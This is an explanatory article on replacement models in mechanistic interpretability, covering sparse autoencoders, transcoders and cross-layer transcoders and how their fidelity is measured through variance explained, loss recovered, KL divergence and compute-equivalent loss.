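# How far replacement models match the neural networks they are used to explain

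## What is a replacement model?

A replacement model is a neural network that researchers build to explain another one. They take a trained network, swap some of its parts for ones that are easier to interpret, and train the new parts to imitate the old. Then they study the result, hoping that what they find also holds for the original network. This is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs.

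One well-known finding of this kind concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argued that Haiku gets there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside some shortcut, rather than only by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. Their evidence begins with an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal units influenced which others on that one prompt. These units belong to a replacement model, in which 30 million new units stand in for Haiku's neurons. Lindsey and colleagues write that the graph describes "mechanisms used by our interpretable replacement model". They used it to form hypotheses about Haiku, which they then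 tested by experiments on Haiku itself.

### The parts of a transformer

Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network to lower its next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a great deal of text. The loss on a single token is 0 if the network gave that token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave one half, and about 2.3 if it gave one tenth.

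In between, the network holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as a fixed code for the token, and each layer then adds to it twice. First comes attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens; this is how "Dallas" can affect a prediction made further along the sentence. Then comes the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. For one token in one layer:

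$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Both steps only add to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting code and everything earlier layers have added.

Inside the MLP, a matrix turns the vector into a larger set of numbers, each number passes through a nonlinear function, and another matrix maps the results back to the original size. A common choice is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. The value of a neuron, or of any other internal unit, on a given input is its activation.

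### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Many neurons in an MLP respond to several things with no evident connection, which makes it hard to explain the MLP by finding out what each neuron responds to. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

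The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks trained for the purpose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example that shows why superposition can be useful. Suppose a network can store only one number, $h$, but needs to keep track of two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either absent (0) or present (1). It can store $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 then means that $f_1$ is present, −1 means that $f_2$ is, and 0 means that neither is. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out and $h$ is 0.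 If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both occur together on one input in ten thousand. Rare features can therefore share space with few errors, and a neuron in such a network will look polysemantic.

If language models use superposition, researchers should look for directions, and there should be more of them than neurons. This is why researchers turned to learned dictionaries, but the premise is now disputed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact. It adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success does not establish that the models use it.

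Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, don't prove that a network uses superposition. If two features are stored at right angles, one per neuron, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues (2023) gave a different counterexample, in which a network has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from words with several meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found that neurons often fire for a shared word form such as "bank", which the standard measures count as two unrelated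 concepts packed together. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real trained network.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) argue that neurons are much more usable than most of the field assumed, although Shabalin and Piotrowski still find them polysemantic once weaker activations count. If they are right, researchers can avoid some of their reliance on a second model.

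### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations $x$ from one place in the network and rebuilds it from a small number of active features. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer language model, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reached the same method independently. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the feature activations $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ are

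$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how active it is on a given $x$, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

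$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, a wide enough dictionary could copy $x$ perfectly with a great many features active at once, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity, so some error is built into the method.

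Researchers would like to penalise the number of active features, whose average per token is called L0. Because a count gives training no smooth slope to follow, they penalise the sum of the activations instead. This also pushes activations down even when the same features stay active, so the reconstruction tends to be too weak. Several later designs exist largely to fix that. Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with 512 neurons in its MLP, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

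A transcoder looks almost identical. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP. The important change is in the error term, which trains an SAE to reconstruct its input but a transcoder to reproduce the MLP's output for $x$.

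A transcoder of this sort covers one layer, so researchers who want to cover a whole network train one for each. These per-layer transcoders (PLTs) have a drawback. When the same information persists through several layers, each transcoder has to learn it afresh, and the resulting graphs fill up with chains of near-duplicates. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used for the Haiku work, lets a feature take its input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activations there and $y^{\ell}$ for the true MLP output,

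$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. The sum means that the prediction for layer 10, say, draws on features from layers 1 to 10, each of which has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The loss again has an error term and a sparsity term, now added up over all layers:

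$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes closer to a count of active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to match. CLTs give simpler graphs. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

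A replacement model for the whole network substitutes the CLT's predictions for every MLP output and leaves attention unchanged.

### From what a layer represents to what it computes

A transcoder has a different training target from an SAE, which changes the kind of claim its dictionary can support. This is easiest to see by following one feature through a layer.

Suppose a researcher has trained one SAE on the vector going into an MLP and another on the vector coming out. The SAEs identify the features present before and after the MLP, but they don't show how the MLP turns the first set into the second. To find out how feature A before the MLP affects feature B after it, the researcher still has to trace A's influence through the original MLP, which may have thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

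Because of those nonlinearities, a feature's effect on a neuron can depend on which other features are active. For example, if a neuron fires only when its total input exceeds 1.5, and features A and C each add 1 to that total, then A makes the neuron fire only when C is also present. A's effect on this neuron, and on anything downstream of it, therefore changes with the rest of the text. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on some input. That one measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the Polish feature might be active on other inputs without activating the later feature.

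A transcoder stands in for the MLP, so the neurons drop out of the account. When transcoder feature $i$ has activation $z_i$, it adds $z_i$ times its decoder vector $d_i$ to the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so this contribution is still there, unaltered, when a later transcoder takes its input. Feature $j$ in that later transcoder measures the stream by taking a dot product with its encoder vector $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is therefore

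$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. If it equals 0.4 and feature $i$ has activation 2, the contribution is 0.8. If the activation doubles, the contribution doubles to 1.6, regardless of any other activations. The total input to feature $j$ is the sum of such contributions and a few other terms. Researchers therefore call the links between transcoder features linear, and this linearity lets them assign a number to each arrow in an attribution graph.

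The linearity has conditions, some of which researchers impose. It holds for the input to a feature, before the feature's threshold applies. Influence also travels between tokens through attention, which is nonlinear because the network recomputes for each input how much each token should draw on the others. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each step by dividing it by a measure of its size, which is nonlinear because the divisor depends on everything in the stream. Ameisen and colleagues deal with both by running the original network on the prompt, recording the attention patterns and divisors, and holding them fixed. The resulting model is linear only for that prompt, and it does not explain why the network attended to some tokens more than others.

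Another drawback is that the dot product comes from the transcoder's weights, so it describes the original network only as far as the transcoder computes what the MLP computes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note by one of the researchers behind the Haiku work, says that the field underrated this problem when it moved from SAEs to transcoders. Olah argues that a poor set of SAE features may make the network's computation hard to follow, but "you won't be misled", because the features only describe activations that are really there. A transcoder can have readable features and a low error and still reach its answers by a different mechanism, which might then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. This is a little generous to SAEs, since people also claim that the network uses the features an SAE finds, and a good reconstruction does not show that.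 But there is still a real difference, because a claim about how features cause one another is a claim about computation, and a transcoder supplies its own computation.

### Same activations, same outputs, same steps

A replacement model can be judged in several ways, one of which is how closely its activations match those of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues reported a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on an 18-layer research model, and 21.7% for their largest on Haiku.

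Another measure of the match is whether the replacement model gives the same outputs as the original. When that same CLT replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so these were not the easiest cases. An error that seems modest when averaged over layers can still change the answer half the time, because errors build up from layer to layer and the later parts of the CLT receive inputs unlike those in training. An error can also change the activations without changing the prediction, if it affects something that later layers ignore.

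A replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original without taking the same steps. Two sorting programs, for example, can return identical lists by different procedures, and comparing the lists won't reveal the difference. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original, one that gives different results on other inputs. They call agreement in the steps mechanistic faithfulness, and they measure it by changing something inside both models and checking whether the same effects follow. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They rank showing that a substitute preserves behaviour below showing that an account predicts the effects of changes it was never fitted to.

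The Dallas graph shows why it helps to distinguish these. Lindsey and colleagues drew it from a local replacement model rather than the plain one, which too often gives a different answer from the original. The local model holds attention fixed for the one prompt and adds the missing error back at every layer and token. Its activations and output then match Haiku's exactly, even if the features are badly wrong, because the correction makes up for whatever the features miss. The local model's output of "Austin" is therefore not evidence that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step.

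## How is the gap measured?

To measure the reconstruction error, researchers have to leave out the correction that makes a local replacement model exact. They can then measure how far the reconstructed activations are from the true ones, or run the original network on the reconstruction and measure how much worse its predictions get. Researchers use several formulas for each, and the same dictionary can score 98% on one formula and 15% on another.

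### Comparing activations

The simplest measure is the squared distance between the true vector and the reconstruction, which training already uses. This squared error is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in a network were ten times larger, an equally good reconstruction would have a squared error a hundred times larger.

Researchers therefore divide the error by a baseline. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, divided by the error of a reconstruction that ignores its input and always returns the average activation. This normalised squared error is the same thing as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

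$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and $\mu$ is the average activation vector. For a transcoder, the MLP's output replaces $x$. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns $\mu$ has an FVU of 1. A worse reconstruction can have an FVU above 1, which makes its variance explained negative.

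Researchers can also normalise the error by $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$, without subtracting the mean, which can change the result a lot. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 9 and individual activations lie at an average squared distance of 1 from it, so that $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$ is 10. A reconstruction with an average squared error of 0.5 then leaves 50% unexplained if the researcher subtracts the mean, but only 5% otherwise. The second figure is lower because it includes the mean activation in what the dictionary explains, even though the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ can supply that constant with no features active.

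The score also depends on the order of averaging. The formula above adds up the errors over all the numbers in the vector before dividing. A researcher could instead calculate a score for each number and average the scores, but Shi and colleagues warn that the two results can differ. For example, one number in a two-number vector might have a variance of 99 and be reproduced perfectly by the dictionary, while the other has a variance of 1 and the dictionary captures none of its variation. The formula above then gives 99%, while averaging the separate scores gives 50%.

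A few unusual tokens can have a similar effect. If one token in a hundred lies at a squared distance of 900 from the mean and the others at a distance of 1, a dictionary that reconstructs the unusual token exactly and returns the mean for the rest explains 90% of the variance. Gao and colleagues avoided this by rescaling every activation vector to length 1 before training.

### Why a score needs a width and an L0

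Variance explained also depends on how many features the dictionary has and how many of them may be active at once. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a separate feature for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be useless because it would only list the activations. Reconstruction also becomes trivial when the number of active features approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

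They measured how much this matters on GPT-4. Their SAEs use an activation function called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so that L0 is exactly $k$. With $n$ for the number of features, they fitted this formula for the normalised error:

$$\text{FVU}(n,k) \approx e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

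For a dictionary of 32,768 features, the formula gives 47% of the variance unexplained with 32 features active and 39% with 128. For about a million features, it gives 36% and 28%. With the same network and training method, the variance explained therefore ranges from 53% to 72% depending on the dictionary size and the number of active features. Gao and colleagues also found that larger networks in the same family need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so comparing networks at equal dictionary sizes isn't fair.

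The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, one person's upload of SAEs for a small Google model, shows how misleading a score can be without L0. One of its dictionaries, at layer 8 with 49,152 features, explains 97% of the variance, but it uses an average of 1,151 active features per token to reconstruct a vector with only 1,536 dimensions. If the variance were spread evenly across those dimensions, keeping 1,151 of them and replacing the rest with their averages would explain about 75% of it without any training.

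### Comparing predictions

A reconstruction error affects the network's output only through what later layers do with it. To measure that effect, researchers splice the reconstruction in. They run the original network as far as the chosen point, replace the true activation with the dictionary's version, and let the remaining layers continue from there. The loss increase is

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

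Suppose the original network has a next-token loss of 2.00, and splicing in a reconstruction raises it to 2.20. The loss increase is 0.20, or 10% of the original loss. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% to 11.1%.

The loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next, and it is averaged over tokens, so better predictions on some can cancel out worse predictions on others. For example, the original network might give the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.25 at another, while the spliced network gives it 0.25 at the first and 0.5 at the second. Their average loss over the two positions is the same, even though their predictions differ at both.

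The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence catches this, because it compares the whole set of probabilities. If $P$ is the original network's prediction and $Q$ the spliced network's, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $t$ that could come next. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so nothing can cancel. In the two-token language it is about 0.14 at one position and 0.13 at the other.

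If the original network's probabilities were exactly right about the text, the average KL divergence would equal the loss increase, which is 0.20 in the invented example. No real network is that accurate, so the two can differ. For example, a reconstruction that corrected one of the network's mistakes would lower the loss but raise the KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore the better measure for someone trying to explain what the network does, including its mistakes.

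### Loss recovered

Neither 0.20 nor 10% tells the reader whether the damage is large for the component in question. Researchers often rescale the loss so that deleting the component scores 0% and the original network scores 100%:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The result depends heavily on the loss after deletion. Suppose that the reconstruction replaces the residual stream halfway through the network. Deleting the stream means setting the whole vector to zero at every token, which leaves the later layers with no information about the text. Say the loss rises to 12.0. This is worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8. Loss recovered is then

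$$\frac{12.0 - 2.20}{12.0 - 2.00} = 98\%$$

Now suppose that the reconstruction replaces the output of one MLP in a deep network. Deleting a single MLP does much less harm, because the residual stream still carries everything the other layers have added. If the loss after deletion is 2.4, loss recovered is

$$\frac{2.4 - 2.20}{2.4 - 2.00} = 50\%$$

The damage to the network's predictions is the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues object to the measure because deleting the residual stream is so destructive that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. In the example, a spliced loss of 3.0 would still count as 90% recovered.

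Their objection is much weaker for an MLP, where deletion is a sensible comparison because it shows how much the MLP contributes. A loss increase of 10% could be a small part of that contribution or nearly all of it, and the reader needs the deletion figure to tell which.

Researchers also delete the activation in different ways. Some set it to zero, as in SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Others replace it with its average over many texts, which Makelov and colleagues favour. Using the average usually raises the loss less than using zero, so the same reconstruction usually gets a lower score. As Shi and colleagues note, loss recovered is not comparable between the two methods.

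### Loss as training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different way to give the loss a scale. They ask how much computation it would take to train an ordinary language model that predicts as well as the spliced one. Language models improve slowly but fairly predictably as developers spend more computation on training them, and a common approximation is that the loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the training compute and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The equivalent share of compute is then

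$$\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{spliced}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in training compute. In the invented example, the share of compute is $(2.00/2.20)^{20}$, or about 15%. The reconstruction with a spliced loss of 3.0 would match a model trained with 0.03% of the compute, even though it recovered 90% of the loss on the residual stream.

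This makes the damage easy to grasp, but the result depends on the curve. If $\alpha$ were 0.10, a spliced loss of 2.20 would correspond to 39% of the compute instead of 15%. Estimating the curve also requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. A developer may have those, but an outside researcher working on a single released model often doesn't. Two models with the same loss can also differ in other ways. A large network with a reconstruction spliced in could keep some abilities that the smaller model lacks and lose others that the smaller model has.

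All of these results describe one reconstruction that raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.20:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase | 2.20 − 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Relative loss increase | 0.20 / 2.00 | 10% |
| Loss recovered, if deletion gives 12.0 | 9.8 / 10.0 | 98% |
| Loss recovered, if deletion gives 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 50% |
| Equivalent training compute, with α = 0.05 | (2.00 / 2.20)²⁰ | 15% |

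A paper could accurately lead with any of these figures. For an SAE on the residual stream, the 98% measures how much better the reconstruction is than no information at all. Few people would care about that comparison, so this figure is the most likely to mislead readers. The 15% measures how good the language model is with the reconstruction in place. The 10% is the easiest to check, but most readers don't know whether a 10% rise in loss is a lot.

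### Testing the descriptions as well

A dictionary could do well on all of these measures even if nobody understood any of its features. The splicing test uses the exact feature activations, whereas a human reader usually works from a label such as "Arabic script". A stricter test would predict each feature's activation from its label, build the reconstruction from those predictions, and splice it in.

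Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that having a large language model make the predictions for a layer with 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 per 4,096-token text at the prices of the time. Gao and colleagues ran a cheaper version on GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. They replaced the English descriptions with automatically generated patterns, each a short string of tokens with some wildcards. The reconstruction preserved more of the network's performance than an account based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. That is a weak baseline, though richer descriptions might well do better.

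### What the large SAE studies reported

The best-known SAE studies of 2023 and 2024 each led with a different measure.

Bricken and colleagues used loss recovered. In their one-layer model, a dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provides, so splicing it in raised the loss 21% as much as deleting the MLP did. Their dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these numbers with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point would take more features than the last. In an appendix, they added that deleting the MLP might be an especially bad baseline, which would make the percentages too high. They also mentioned informal experiments in which they trained a new transformer with a small MLP and reached similarly high percentages. If a small MLP can do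 this, a high percentage does not show that the dictionary has captured most of what the original MLP does.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle layer. They measured accuracy by variance explained, which was at least 65% for all three, so up to 35% was missing. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Because the 65% bound is the same for every size, it doesn't show how much the larger dictionaries gained. The nominal sizes are also misleading, because about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

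Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that such figures settle little. They wrote that it was unclear how to balance accuracy against sparsity, or how to tell whether the balance was a good one. They called the quantity they minimised in training "only a proxy" for interpretability, their real goal.

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. Splicing it in raised the loss to a level that corresponds to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By the other measure, reported in a footnote, the same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss. As in the invented example, both results are accurate but leave very different impressions. On the curve used in that example, a model trained with 10% of the compute would have a loss about 12% higher, though GPT-4's curve may differ.

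The 79%, 65% and 98.2% measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that SAEs worked worst on Claude and best on GPT-4. The 65% is a share of variance. The other two are shares of loss, but one uses a baseline from deleting an MLP and the other uses a baseline from deleting the entire residual stream.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on open models often gives the loss increase directly. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs and transcoders for the MLPs of several small models. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a plain linear map from the MLP's input to its output:

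$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

They spliced each into its model and measured the loss on 500,000 tokens of web text. The last three columns of the table give the rise in loss as a percentage:

| Original network | Features | Active features (k) | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
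| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

These increases are much smaller than the 10% in the invented example, but they come from replacing MLP outputs, which are a much smaller part of the network's computation than the residual stream. They still aren't negligible. On the curve from that example, a 1.6% rise is equivalent to cutting training compute by about 27%, and a 0.53% rise to cutting it by about 10%. Replacing every layer at once is a much harder test.

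The skip transcoder increased the loss least in every row. Part of this advantage comes from its linear map, which is active on every token and is not made of features. Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of that map to future work, so the smaller loss increase does not mean that the readable features account for more of the MLP. The plain transcoder increased the loss more than the SAE in both rows that include it. It also did unexpectedly worse with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests that differences of this size may partly depend on how well a particular training run went. The table does not give the layers, even though the same method can do better at one depth than another.

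For variance explained, Shi and colleagues reproduce a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to open SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With $n$ for the number of features,

$$\text{FVU}(n) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31% unexplained for 16,384 features, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million, so making the dictionary 64 times wider removes less than a third of the error. If the curve continued, the constant would leave about 19% unexplained however wide the dictionary became. That figure extrapolates beyond the widths that Engels and colleagues measured, and it doesn't show what a different kind of dictionary could achieve. The formula also has no term for L0, so it wouldn't apply to dictionaries with many more or many fewer active features. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 levels off similarly, at about 20% with 32 active features.

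Because these choices matter, the more useful releases provide many dictionaries for the same place in the network. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduces a set of open dictionaries from Google DeepMind. The set includes SAEs and transcoders with a range of widths and L0 values at four depths of each model (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%), and its residual-stream SAEs have up to a million features. Users can then plot error against L0 and compare two designs at the same sparsity.

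According to Shi and colleagues, SAEBench covers more than 200 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with seven designs, three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and six target levels of L0. Chanin (2026) audited several of its measures and found that those based on reconstruction distinguished dictionaries best. Small differences may still be noise. Chanin estimated that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.9 times the measure's standard deviation across random seeds for the difference to be reliable.

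SAEBench's results give a reason to doubt that reconstruction is the right thing to measure, even though its scores are less noisy. Among dictionaries of about 65,000 features with an L0 between 40 and 200, a design called Matryoshka BatchTopK led on five of the eight measures but was middling on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

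## Why do variance explained and downstream loss disagree?

Variance explained weights each direction in a layer's activations by how much the activations vary along it, while the loss increase from splicing in a reconstruction depends on how much the later layers use that direction. The two measures can therefore disagree when a direction has high variance but no effect on the output, or low variance but a large effect.

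Suppose each activation consists of just two numbers, $u$ and $v$, which vary independently. The variance of $u$ is 99, and the output doesn't depend on it. The other number, $v$, is +1 on half of the tokens and −1 on the rest, so its variance is 1. The next token is always "yes" or "no", and the network computes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.2v}}$$

This gives "yes" a probability of 90% when $v$ is +1 and 10% when $v$ is −1. If those odds are right, the network's loss is 0.32. If a reconstruction replaces $v$ with its average of 0, the probability is always 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. A dictionary with room for only one of the two numbers would then score as follows, taking deletion to mean replacing both with their averages:

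| What the dictionary keeps | Variance explained | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ only | 99% | 0.37 | 0% |
| $v$ only | 1% | 0 | 100% |

A dictionary trained on squared error would keep $u$, because dropping $u$ adds 99 to the error and dropping $v$ adds only 1. It would explain 99% of the variance, but the network running on it would do no better than chance.

GPT-2 small contains something close to $u$. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) examines the direction along which the activations entering layer 10 vary most. Much of that variation comes from the first token of each text, where the activations are enormous. At later tokens, the exact value along this direction hardly matters. When Braun and colleagues replaced it at all of those tokens with values from other texts,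 the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions they tried. An ordinary SAE still reproduced this direction faithfully, and it had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from the direction. An SAE trained mainly on the network's output had 2 features in the same cluster.

### Errors of the same size can do different damage

Squared error depends on the length of the error, not its direction. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much the direction matters, using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each token, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the true activation. The two points have the same squared error, and so the same variance explained. But over 2 million tokens, splicing in the reconstruction gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as splicing in the random point,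 depending on the layer.

The gap remained when Gurnee changed only one token in each text, so errors accumulating across tokens weren't its only cause. It was much smaller for SAEs on attention outputs, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological. If these errors systematically fall where the network is most sensitive, lowering reconstruction error might not make SAEs more faithful.

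A random point turned out to be a weak baseline, though. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. If the later layers responded to only 100 of them, on average 13% of a random error's squared length would lie in those 100. Real activations are concentrated in some directions, and an SAE's errors probably are too, so a far larger share of their squared length could easily lie in the dimensions that the later layers respond to.

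Heimersheim and Mendel, in an interim report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a more realistic kind of random change. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the true activation towards them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this. The direction from a true activation $x$ to an artificial one $x'$ is $x' - x$, which contains $-x$. Moving that way partly erases the original activation, and this does damage of its own. They proposed using the difference between two artificial activations instead:

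$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\frac{x'_1 - x'_2}{\|x'_1 - x'_2\|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of the change.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's original result, but the SAE errors no longer looked unusual against the new baseline. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values gave nearly the same KL divergence as the baseline. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain this variation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) say in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappeared under the new baseline, which slightly overstates these results.

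After the correction, SAE errors no longer look unusually harmful, but variance explained and downstream loss still disagree. Two errors of equal length can produce KL divergences that differ several-fold, depending on their directions. Matching the baseline means only that an SAE's error does about as much damage as a typical realistic error of the same size, so training on squared error hasn't shifted the errors toward harmless directions.

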